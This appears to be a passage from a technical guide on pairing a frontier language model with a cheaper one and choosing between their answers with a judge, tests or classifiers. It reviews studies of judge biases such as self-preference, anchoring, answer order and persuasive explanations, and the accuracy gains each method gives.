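The lift condition shows how narrow the stronger model's success was. It had been right alone on 73.2% of these questions and the weaker model on the other 26.8%, so the damage pool was 2.7 times the headroom. The rescue rate therefore had to be more than 2.7 times the damage rate. Zhang and Shrestha give rates of 53% to 60% for rescue and 21% to 23% for damage, but they pool stronger and weaker judges, so they don't describe the stronger judge. Its own rates have to fit the accuracies in the table. Averaged over the two orders, this means

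0.268α − 0.732γ = 0.015

Many combinations of α and γ satisfy this equation. A damage rate of 10% goes with a rescue rate of 33%, 20% with 60%, and 30% with 88%. The ratio of rescue rate to damage rate stays between 2.9 and 3.3 across this range. A judge with a ratio of 3 improves on the stronger model when the accuracy gap is less than twice the headroom.

The next table applies the middle combination, a 60% rescue rate and a 20% damage rate, to more accurate frontier models. As in the 90/80 example, it assumes half the headroom that independent errors would give.

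| Accuracy gap | Lift with a 90% accurate frontier model | Lift with a 95% accurate frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| 4 points | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| 8 points | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 10 points | −0.4 | −1.2 |

With this judge, the arrangement stops gaining accuracy when the cheaper model trails by about 8 points if the frontier model is 90% accurate, and by between 4 and 5 points if it is 95% accurate. The other two combinations of rates move these limits by only about a point. The tolerable gap shrinks as the frontier model improves because it makes fewer errors for the arrangement to correct. The 90/80 pair would lose a little accuracy because its gap is 10 points.

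These rates come from models of at most 72 billion parameters without extended reasoning, so they would have to be measured separately for a current frontier model. A wider gap could be acceptable with a better judge. Extended reasoning made Qwen3-8B less likely to follow a weaker model, which suggests a lower damage rate, but it might also make a model more confident in its own wrong answers. Zhang and Shrestha also had three Qwen3 models review one another, all using extended reasoning. Each model solved 96% to 98% of the problems alone, which left too little room for improvement to measure any benefit.

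### When checking is easier than solving

In the third-call test, judges often returned to their own wrong answers. In their study of models as checkers, Zhou and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. And when they make an early mistake, such as missing a case, the rest of the solution follows consistently from it, so the wrong solution reads well. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

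Checkers also tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On hard problems, they can reject a correct answer because their own is wrong. In 39% of the cases where a checker rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its working contained a solving mistake.

A more capable checker doesn't necessarily solve this. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability on medium-difficulty problems. On hard problems, it levelled off at about 65% in mathematics, where guessing would give 50%, and hardly rose in the other domains. A judge is probably worth paying for mainly on tasks the frontier model gets right only some of the time, rather than on tasks it can't solve.

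Checking also helps more on some tasks than on others. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, with checkers that accepted or rejected each answer. They measured how much more often accepted answers were right than the solver's answers overall. This gain was larger for school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual or scientific knowledge, since checking a fact usually requires knowing it. Matrix multiplication also gave smaller gains, because there is no shortcut for checking the product.

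Lu and colleagues found that checking worked best when the solver and checker came from different model families, and worst when a model checked its own answers. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs, compared with 1% to 2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

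That apparent advantage of using a partner from another family is a gain over the solver, which doesn't show that the pair beats the strong model alone. When a strong model checks a weak one, part of the gain may come from the strong model's greater capability.

Ease of checking only partly determines the lift. Zhang and Shrestha's classifier gained 2.1 points on knowledge questions and 1.2 in mathematics, the reverse of what Lu and colleagues' ranking suggests. Average headroom in Zhang and Shrestha's pairs was about 8.7% in knowledge and 5.4% in mathematics, which probably explains most of the difference. Their classifier also used features such as token probabilities and answer lengths, so it did not need factual knowledge.

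### Tests on recent commercial models

The best 2026 test of review on frontier models is *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They gave 116 medium and hard programming contest problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to GPT-5.5, which they ran through OpenAI's Codex tool. A reviewer saw the problem and the draft program but could not run code.

| First draft | Reviewer | Solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
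|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | none | 91.4% | 22.6 cents | 86 s |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 71.6% | 19.0 cents | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 44.3 cents | 112 s |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 38.2 cents | 118 s |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 38.9 cents | 136 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 31.2 cents | 68 s |

Having Opus review GPT-5.5's drafts raised GPT-5.5's score by 18.1 points, but the pair solved two fewer tasks than Opus alone and cost almost twice as much. Zhang and Shrestha call this pattern capability transfer. GPT-5.5 also gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts, so a good part of the improvement needed no second model. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's drafts, it fixed 3 failures and broke 13 working programs.

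Xiang and colleagues did not show a judge two independent programs, but we can still use the lift condition to make a rough estimate for this pair. The accuracy gap is 19.8 points, and Opus failed 8.6% of the tasks. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all of those, which is very unlikely, the judge's rescue rate would need to be 3.3 times its damage rate. That is at the top of the range estimated above for the stronger judge, so this pair looks poorly suited to selection without running the code.

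Having one model review another's answers can be more accurate than using the stronger model alone when the two are close in accuracy. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) analysed four small commercial models reviewing each other's answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions chosen to produce disagreement. On the 1,000 held-out questions, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini each got 803 right alone. Both then reviewed the answers of Haiku-5-5, which had 786 right.

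GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 errors and spoiled 66 right answers, finishing with 813 correct, ten more than it managed alone. That gain is small enough to be chance. Haiku-4-5 corrected 98 errors but spoiled 122 right answers, finishing with 762. Accuracy at solving was therefore of little use in predicting skill at reviewing, and the two reviewers differed almost entirely in how many right answers they spoiled. This is a good reason to measure the frontier model's damage rate directly instead of inferring it from a leaderboard.

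Bui and Mai's data also contain a case where independent answers scored higher than reviewed ones. When GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest partner for review, wrote the first answer, even the best reviewer reached only 78.0%. The rival model's independent answer, released without review, would have scored 80.3%.

Some developers consider having the cheaper model criticise the frontier model's work instead. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by planting 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer, did no better at finding them than Opus 4.6 did in a fresh session.

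One review by Opus plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. Song measured only whether reviewers found errors, and someone must still decide which suspected errors are real.

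### Returning a choice or a new answer

In these experiments, every review prompt that produced a final solution asked the model to write that solution out in full, even if the model meant to keep the existing one. This lets the model damage a good answer. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 replaced a working program that used a sorted list with one built on a different data structure, and the new program failed. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide, before it writes anything, whether to intervene.

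In a stricter version, called selection, the frontier model returns only the label of the better candidate. It then can't spoil an answer that both models got right or repair one that both got wrong, so whether selection is better depends on how often each would otherwise happen. When the stronger model was the reviewer in Zhang and Shrestha's experiments, it repaired 2.4% of mathematics questions that both models had missed and spoiled 0.9% that both had solved. In programming, it repaired 2.4% and spoiled 2.3%.

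These figures are for review, and a judge with two candidates may behave differently. They suggest that returning a label is the better default for code, because rewriting gained almost nothing and a small edit can break a working program. In mathematics, letting the frontier model write a new solution may be worthwhile. In both cases, the software should store the two original candidates so that people can tell whether a wrong final answer came from a bad choice or from the rewriting.

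## Errors and biases of the frontier model as judge

Some biases make the judge prefer one candidate regardless of content. Preferring the frontier model's answer lowers both the rescue rate and the damage rate, while preferring the cheaper model's answer raises both. Other errors make it harder for the judge to tell right answers from wrong ones, which brings the two rates closer together. Identifying which problem a judge has requires logs of both candidates, their order and the verdict, as well as known answers for at least some tasks.

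### Preference for its own answer

The frontier model may favour its own answer because the wording or method is familiar. Even without this bias, it should pick its own answer most of the time, because that answer is usually right. In the 90/80 example, a perfect judge would pick the frontier model's answer on 78% of the tasks that only one model gets right. If the judge picks its own answer four times out of five, that is therefore not evidence of bias.

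A better check uses the tasks that both models got right, which make up 76% of the example, because correctness can't explain a preference there. If the judge still picks its own answer on 80% of them, there must be another reason, although it could just be clearer working. Having a model from a third company judge the same pairs helps to show whether the judge is biased toward its own answers.

Even that comparison needs care, because some judges are stricter than others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) had several open-weight models mark Qwen3-4B's answers to school mathematics questions.

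| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, marking its own work | 65% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 97% |

Qwen3-4B accepted far more of its own wrong answers than Llama did, which could reflect self-preference or general leniency. Llama also rejected a quarter of the right answers, and Gemma, from another company, was more lenient than Qwen3-4B. These are small models, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to a frontier model, but the difficulty of telling leniency from self-preference will.

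Open-ended work has no answer key, so telling whether a model's preference is biased or deserved takes human judges who don't know who wrote what. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI-written reviews of research papers with reviews by well-paid experts, and an AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors did too, which makes the AI judge's preference hard to dismiss as bias.

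Removing a tilt towards the frontier model's answer can also make results worse. In the 90/80 example, the damage pool is 3.5 times the headroom, so a tilt improves accuracy if it lowers the rescue rate by less than 3.5 points for each point it takes off the damage rate. A judge with a 60% rescue rate and a 20% damage rate is 0.4 points less accurate than the frontier model alone. If a stronger tilt lowered those rates to 45% and 10%, the result would be 0.4 points more accurate than the frontier model alone. With an outside judge, the frontier model no longer judges its own answers, but this adds another supplier and the new judge may be worse.

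### Giving way to the other answer

A judge can also abandon its own correct answer because another model disagrees, as the anchored reviewers in the previous section did. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often switching answers in response to other models helps and how often it harms. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model then saw answers from six invented peers and answered again, with its own first answer still in the conversation.

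When three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models dropped 15.6% of their own right answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models dropped 62.9%. Unanimity had a smaller effect when the peers were right, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

The two unanimous conditions resemble the damage pool and the headroom, so dividing the result for one condition by the result for the other gives a rough version of the α/γ ratio.

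| Model | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right | Right answers dropped, all peers wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.2% | 95.5% | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0% | 79.6% | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.9% | 61.3% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.0% | 18.4% | 0.27 |
| All four | 51.5% | 62.9% | 0.82 |

The ratio has to exceed 1 even when the two models are equally accurate. Only Qwen2.5-7B's did, because it copied nearly every answer it saw. Real adjudication is less extreme, since the judge sees one opposing answer, usually with working it can check, whereas the peers in Qu et al.'s study gave no reasons. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably also harder. I expect a current frontier model to do much better, but the gap between the two rates is a reason to measure both.

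Part of the effect comes from asking the model again. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. Asking a judge again without showing it a competing answer provides a control for how often it changes its answer for this reason.

When the judge writes out a final answer, anchoring is easy to recognize because the judge usually repeats a candidate's wrong answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examined 82 cases in which a model abandoned a correct answer after reading a peer's message. In 77 of them, the model adopted the peer's wrong answer. A final answer that matches neither candidate suggests a mistake in the rewriting instead.

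Generic prompts did little to fix the problem. In Qu and colleagues' tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong. Asking the model to reconsider made it less willing to change any answer. That reluctance could suit a pair with a large damage pool, but asking the model to reconsider requires an extra response on every task.

### Hiding which model wrote what

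Labelling the source of an answer can make models more likely to accept it. When Qu and colleagues gave one of the peers in a split group a title such as "team leader", the models abandoned 20.6% of their right answers, up from 15.6%, and corrected slightly fewer wrong ones. Adding more titled peers led more models to choose the answer those peers supported, whether or not it was right. But in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the identity of a manuscript's author made little difference to the models' reviews.

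Hiding the models' names is easy, because the software only has to label the outputs "Response A" and "Response B". To find out whether names affect a particular judge's decisions, a tester can rerun some logged decisions with the names shown and then with the names swapped. The answers are the same in both runs, so any consistent change comes from the names.

Neutral labels don't hide writing style, so the frontier model may still favour answers written like its own. They also hide the useful fact that the frontier model is right more often. It's better to build that fact into a rule outside the judge, such as keeping the frontier model's answer unless the case for switching is strong, because the developer can then adjust the rule using measured results.

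### The order of the candidates

Judges can also favour an answer because of its position. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked recent models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models whose probabilities shifted most tended to be the least accurate.

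In the third-call test described earlier, the order of the answers changed the stronger model's accuracy by only one point, but many verdicts could have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out. If the frontier model's answer always comes first, it is impossible to tell from the logs whether the model prefers the first position or its own work. Randomising the order and recording it makes it possible to separate the two at no cost, but does not correct individual errors.

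Judging each pair in both orders catches verdicts that depend on position. The software can then require the cheaper model's answer to win both times before returning it. A second call is needed only if the first picks the cheaper model's answer, since a first verdict for the frontier model already settles the result. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, a call that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 costs 2.2 cents. Running both calls at once is faster but gives up the saving from skipping the second.

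Averaging the judge's results over both orders removes its overall lean towards one position, but doesn't help it tell which output is better. Baig and colleagues did this, and the models with the strongest position effects still scored worst.

### Length, explanations and confident style

Judges find it harder to reject a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that can read both images and text. Adding a plain, plausible explanation lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected by 12.7 percentage points. An explanation written to persuade lowered it by about the same amount, 12.5 points.

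The open models were more vulnerable, dropping by about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary models dropped by 4 to 13 points, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations. The judges also reversed verdicts that had seemed certain. They accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had rated "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the explanation offered no support.

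In the parallel arrangement, both candidates usually include an explanation, so some of the effect should cancel out. It remains a problem when the wrong answer is better written. It lowers the rescue rate if the frontier model wrote that answer, and raises the damage rate if the cheaper model did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that having a model rewrite a research paper raised AI reviewers' scores through changes in style.

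Length is a less reliable warning sign. Earlier studies found that judges favour longer answers, but in Zhou's experiments, the wrong answers that fooled judges became shorter on average as they became more convincing. A rule that penalises long answers would have missed these tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic.

A tester can check for this bias by stripping the explanations from a sample of logged candidates and seeing which verdicts change. Explanations are still useful to the judge in real use, because the working often exposes an error. Rewriting both candidates in the same plain format would keep the working, but it needs another model call and could introduce new mistakes.

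### Committing to an answer first

The stated reason for a verdict can be detailed but wrong. Gozel ran a search in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote batches of programs and an evaluator chose the best two to seed the next batch. Half of each program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. A separate set of hidden tests measured whether the programs worked.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. The search produced programs that also merged intervals with a gap between them, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). In one run, the evaluator gave a high score to 90 of 96 programs that failed the hidden tests, and in another, to 93 of 96. In one verdict, Opus quoted the faulty line, described what it did and gave it as a reason for full marks.

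*Commit-first judging* tries to prevent this. The judge solves the task and writes down its own answer, then accepts a candidate only if it matches. In Zhou's test, a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong mathematics answers when told to recompute the solution while marking, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so its own error rate limits how often this can happen.

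This seems to contradict the previous section, where telling reviewers to answer first within one call didn't help. Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of its school mathematics questions alone, whereas Zhang and Shrestha's reviewers were given many questions they couldn't reliably solve.

Gozel's results also depended on whether the judge could do the task. On the interval task, commit-first judging cut the number of falsely approved programs to zero in both runs. Opus had solved that task in only one of three separate attempts, so some of this success may have been luck. On a task about reading durations from text, commit-first judging raised the number of falsely approved programs from 37 and 41 under ordinary judging to 50 and 75. Opus's own solution accepted malformed input, and the search favoured programs with the same fault.

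A stronger model wasn't always a better judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and as an ordinary judge it wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs. With so few tasks and attempts, the study demonstrates the problem more than it estimates how common it is. Asking each judge to solve all four of the study's tasks three times cost about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus, which is cheap enough to do before trusting a judge. None of the 24 relevant ready-made configurations that Gozel examined used commit-first judging.

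This defence doesn't work unchanged in the parallel arrangement, because the frontier model's candidate is already its committed answer. If the software accepts the cheaper model's answer only when the two match, it always returns the frontier model's answer and the lift is zero. In the headroom, where a rescue is possible, that answer is wrong by definition.

Having the frontier model solve the task again and pick whichever candidate matches its new answer would add the price of another full frontier answer. By the earlier estimate, the second attempt would correct the first on only 1.8% of tasks, less than half of a 4% headroom.

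### Shared blind spots

The hardest errors to find in the logs are those where both candidates and the judge make the same mistake, because the candidates agree and the judge approves. In the 90/80 example, both models fail on 6% of tasks. If their wrong answers matched as often as in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, about 3% to 5% of the agreed answers would be wrong. The frontier model alone is wrong 10% of the time, so agreement is useful but not conclusive evidence that an answer is correct.

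Adding judges helps less if they all favor answers that look convincing. Suppose half of the wrong answers read well and half read badly, and each of two judges accepts 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If the judges were independent, 25% of the wrong answers would pass both, but here 41% do. When Zhou required judges from three model families to approve an answer, they still accepted 44% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers, and 55% after Qwen3-4B had trained on its own verdicts.

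*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared up to eight models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with human scores about as well as other humans did. But pooling all eight gave only as much information about scores as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Together, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

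Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In another part of the study, nine models acted as the final decision-maker. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews.

That last comparison favours the human reviews, since the conferences used those reviews to make their decisions. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models noticed. So the study fits with King and Worthington's finding that AI reviews can beat expert ones, and one AI review may be excellent even if the next seven mostly repeat it.

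Some apparent blind spots may be errors in the human labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models each repeated 80 or 81 of 84 errors that a commercial classifier called Jev had made with high confidence. One explanation the paper considers is that the human labels contradicted what the marking criteria clearly indicated. It's worth having a person recheck the label before blaming the judges for an error they all make.

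Yuxiang Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. In practice, finding shared errors requires evidence from outside the models. If 4% of agreed answers are wrong, a person who checks 100 of them at random will find about four errors, so the work involved depends mostly on how long each check takes.

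### Judging work that is hard to check

For essays, research plans and designs, testers measure a judge by how often it agrees with experts. The judge is useful only if it agrees with them more often than a rule of always keeping the frontier model's version would. If experts prefer the frontier model's version 65% of the time, a judge that matches them 60% of the time gives worse results than that rule.

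Baig and colleagues' test suggests that current models may struggle to meet that standard. It contains 92 pairs of research proposals, each chosen because a researcher had confidently rated one proposal well above the other. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, favored it 60% of the time, and the other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

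With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so small differences between models mean little. The human standard is also imperfect. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought both the researchers and the models could have done better with more resources.

Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60% but used more output tokens, and most of the other models didn't benefit consistently. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. That's a small sample, and an adjudicator usually needs to see the user's request, but a similar bias could make it choose the more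 literal answer over the better one.

Numerical ratings are no easier to rely on. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), a Claude Haiku model rated 7% of 150 papers as worth at least a weak acceptance, while a Gemini Pro model did so for 99%. The models also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. A Claude Sonnet model gave a different rating on a second review in only 6% of cases, so a judge's consistency doesn't show that other judges would agree with it.

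Allowing the judge to return an undecided verdict is sensible, but it may not use the option often enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges often picked a side on conflicting evidence even when their instructions allowed an undecided verdict. Making them break down the evidence first reduced this problem in three of four judges. For the strongest judge, most of the problem remained, and much of the improvement came from wrongly labelling one-sided evidence as conflicting. The safer default is to keep the frontier model's output until blind human comparisons show that letting the judge switch to the cheaper model's output improves the results.

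## Deciding with tests, votes and small classifiers, and handling a failed decision

Many choices between two candidates can be made without the frontier model. If both models answered 11 to the divisor question from the first section, no decision is needed. If one answered 11 and the other 10, a few lines of code can count the divisors of every number below 1,000 and find the correct answer in a fraction of a second. Familiar wording and confident explanations don't change the result, so this check avoids most of the biases in the previous section. It also costs far less than a second frontier call.

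It makes sense to try the cheap, dependable checks before the expensive, fallible ones.

| Order | Check | Settles the choice when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the two final answers | they match |
| 2 | Run tests, a calculation or a proof checker | only one candidate passes |
| 3 | Check the cited sources | only one answer has support |
| 4 | Ask a small classifier | its confidence is above a set threshold |
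| 5 | Ask the frontier model | it returns a valid choice |
| 6 | Return the frontier model's own answer | nothing above has settled it |

Few applications will need all six. A coding tool might use only the tests and the last step.

### Starting with an agreement gate

An *agreement gate* skips the judge call when the two final answers match. This doesn't make selection less accurate, because either candidate would give the same result. In the 90/80 example, exactly one model is right on 18% of tasks and both are wrong on 6%. If the models give the same wrong answer in about half of the cases where both are wrong, they disagree on roughly 21% of tasks, and the gate avoids about four out of five judge calls.

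With only two candidates, a vote can do no more than this gate, because it has no majority to settle a disagreement.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when the two models are closely related. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four OpenAI models tried to identify the step where an AI agent's failed run went wrong. The two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with GPT-5.5 or o3, so treating all four as independent would have overstated their reliability.

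The gate has to compare meanings, not exact text. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), scoring treated "thirty-two degrees Celsius" and "32 °C" as a mismatch, and did the same with "Oxygen therapy" and "oxygen supplementation". Simple code can standardize numbers, units and dates, but synonyms are harder. When in doubt, the gate should report a disagreement, because a false match can hide the only correct answer, while a false disagreement only adds an unnecessary judge call.

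Comparing the text of programs is nearly useless because there are many ways to write the same function. In Zhang and Shrestha's coding tests, the two models in a pair never wrote identical programs. The software can instead run both programs on the same inputs and compare what they return.

### Coverage and conversion

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called SELF-POT to find out how much a model gains from extra attempts at a task. Its design separates two ways of failing. *Coverage* is the share of tasks on which at least one candidate is right. *Conversion* is the share of those covered tasks on which the system actually submits a right answer. For selection,

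accuracy = coverage × conversion

For a frontier model and a cheaper one, coverage is the frontier model's accuracy plus the headroom, which is 94% in the 90/80 example. The frontier model alone converts 90 of those 94 points, or 95.7%, so the arrangement helps only if its conversion is higher than that. The judge with a 60% rescue rate and a 10% damage rate reaches 96.8%.

SELF-POT covers mathematics, programming and agent tasks, but coverage is defined only for mathematics and programming, where every candidate exists before the choice. Yang and colleagues fixed the test set before running any method. Five low-cost models each wrote three candidates per task, read them and named the best one. The judge was therefore never a frontier model, and it never chose between candidates from different models. Yang and colleagues later applied other choice rules to the saved candidates, so the study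 does show very clearly how much the rule matters when the candidates stay the same.

### Letting tests choose between programs

The programming part had 100 contest problems, so the five models made 500 submissions. At least one candidate was right for 457 of those submissions.

| How the system chose | Correct out of 500 | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice to make | 419 | – |
| Model judge | 376 | 82% |
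| Model judge, or the first non-empty candidate if it failed | 437 | 96% |
| Example tests | 453 | 99% |
| Example tests, with the judge only for ties | 452 | 99% |

With three candidates and a judge, the models did worse than with a single attempt. Most of the loss came from missing choices rather than poor ones, since 64 of the 81 covered tasks that the judged system failed ended without a valid choice. On 359 tasks every recorded candidate was correct, so any choice would have worked, yet the system submitted only 315 correct programs. Returning the first non-empty candidate whenever the judge gave no usable answer recovered 61 submissions without another model call.

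The example tests were the sample inputs and outputs printed with each problem. The software ran every candidate on them and kept the one that passed the most, choosing the earliest if there was a tie. The final grade came from separate hidden tests. The judge could also run the examples, so it had access to the same test results as the software.

The tests did better partly, but not only, because they always returned an answer. On the 98 tasks with both right and wrong candidates, the tests picked a right program 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with its fallback. The tests succeeded on every one of these tasks where the judge did, plus 16 more.

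Ties were common but rarely affected the result. Two or more candidates shared the top score on 465 of the 498 tasks with saved candidates. In 426 of those ties every top candidate was right, and in 26 every one was wrong. A judge could make a difference in only the other 13, and taking the earliest candidate was already right in 9 of them. A frontier model would surely judge better than these low-cost models did, but the tests left only four covered tasks unsolved, so even a perfect judge could have solved at most four more.

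Contest problems suit this method unusually well because they come with examples, and every correct candidate passed them. Ordinary software may have few tests or none, and tests that a model writes for itself can repeat its misunderstanding of the task. Six of the seven programs that Claude Opus 5.5 got wrong on this benchmark failed only because numpy, a common library, was missing from the test environment. In the parallel arrangement, a fault like that would cause right answers from the frontier model to be rejected, so the test machine needs the same libraries as the machine where the code will be used. It should also run candidates without network access and with limits on memory and time, as Yang and colleagues did.

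The rule would be to keep the frontier model's program unless the cheaper model's passes more tests. If the tests are sound, the damage rate should be close to zero, because a correct program passes them all. The rescue rate depends on how many of the frontier model's errors the tests expose.

### Checking calculations and proofs

Software can also check some mathematical results by substituting a solution into its equation, recomputing a sum, or trying every case of a small counting problem. A proof assistant such as Lean can check each step of a formal proof, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. A check that the developer wrote in advance is safer than one that the frontier model writes after reading both candidates, because the latter still relies on the model's judgment.

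The models got no such feedback on the competition problems in SELF-POT. At least one answer was right in 209 of the 292 sets of three candidates. The judge with a fallback submitted 186 correct answers, and a three-way vote submitted 182. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 percentage points in the vote's favour to 4.1 in the judge's, so the difference could easily be noise. A second grading program marked 194 of the judge's choices and 189 of the vote's as correct.

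The fallback recovered only one answer here. The judges usually returned a valid choice, but sometimes it was wrong. Qwen3-Next had a correct candidate on 38 problems but submitted a correct answer on only 30, and in all eight losses the judge chose a wrong candidate. A stronger judge may well help with such losses. A vote can't replace the judge in the parallel arrangement, because there are only two candidates, so a mathematics question that no calculation can settle has to go to a classifier or to the frontier model.

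### Checking a cited source

For factual questions, the software can check whether a candidate's cited passage supports its answer. This usually takes a model call, but the task is much narrower than choosing between two full answers. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026) tested the idea with five small models running on one laptop-class machine. Each model searched Wikipedia or research abstracts, answered the question and cited up to three passages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then received one sentence stating the answer and one cited passage, and classified the passage as supporting the answer, contradicting it or doing neither.

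A fixed rule chose the most common answer, switching only if a cited passage supported a different one. On 1,000 questions, it was 85.0% accurate, compared with 77.1% for a plain majority vote. Part of that gain came from how the two methods handled ties, which the majority vote broke at random.

On the 526 questions where the models gave a mix of right and wrong answers, the rule fixed 91 of the vote's 150 errors and introduced errors on 12 of the 376 questions the vote had right. That is a rescue rate of 61% and a damage rate of 3.2%. The ratio between them is 19, far above the 3.5 that the 90/80 pair needs. But correcting a vote among small models is much easier than correcting a frontier model, so the same rates are unlikely to hold with a frontier model.

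The rule still failed to meet a limit that Grainulation had set in advance. Allowing for chance, the true damage rate could have been as high as 5.5%, above the 5% limit. Grainulation then changed the rule to keep the starting answer whenever a source already supported it. With five different models, the revised rule fixed 73 errors and introduced 3. This second run used the same questions, so it is weak evidence of how the rule would do on new ones.

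The passages seem to have mattered. When Grainulation removed them or swapped in unrelated text, 76 of the 91 fixes disappeared. But a passage can support a wrong answer. For example, one that calls Sydney the capital of Australia supports the answer "Sydney".

Sonnet did better when it saw the passages and chose among the answers directly. This method was right on 93.9% of the mixed questions, compared with 86.5% for the source-checking rule, and it cost less. Grainulation's case for the rule is that it records which passage caused each switch, and that a developer can try a new rule on saved checks without paying for them again.

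This trial is small and compares the rule with a vote, not with Sonnet answering alone, so it can't show that source checks would improve on a frontier model. But the revised rule adapts naturally to two candidates. The software keeps the frontier model's answer if its source supports it, and switches to the cheaper model's answer only if that answer has support and the frontier model's doesn't.

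### Small classifiers

When no outside evidence is available, a small classifier can estimate which candidate is more likely to be right. Zhang and Shrestha's classifier, described earlier, uses measurements such as token probabilities and answer lengths. For mathematics and knowledge tasks, it needed 1,000 labelled questions for each pair of models.

The classifier scored an average of 1.2 points higher than the stronger model. Its gain was statistically clear in 19 of the 48 pairs, and it was not clearly worse in any pair. The labels were essential, since a simpler rule that returned whichever answer had the higher average token probability scored 3.7 points below the stronger model. Some providers don't give customers these probabilities, so this design may not be possible with some frontier models.

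JEV, the commercial classifier in the same study, is made by TypeSafe AI. It takes a question, the candidates and a set of allowed labels, and returns a probability for each label without writing any text. Zhang and Shrestha called it only when the answers differed, ran it with the candidates in both orders and averaged the results. Their method scored 4.1 points higher than the stronger model and was clearly better in 42 of the 48 pairs, for at most 21 cents per 1,000 questions. The gain was 5.5 points on knowledge questions, 3.7 on mathematics and 2.0 on code.

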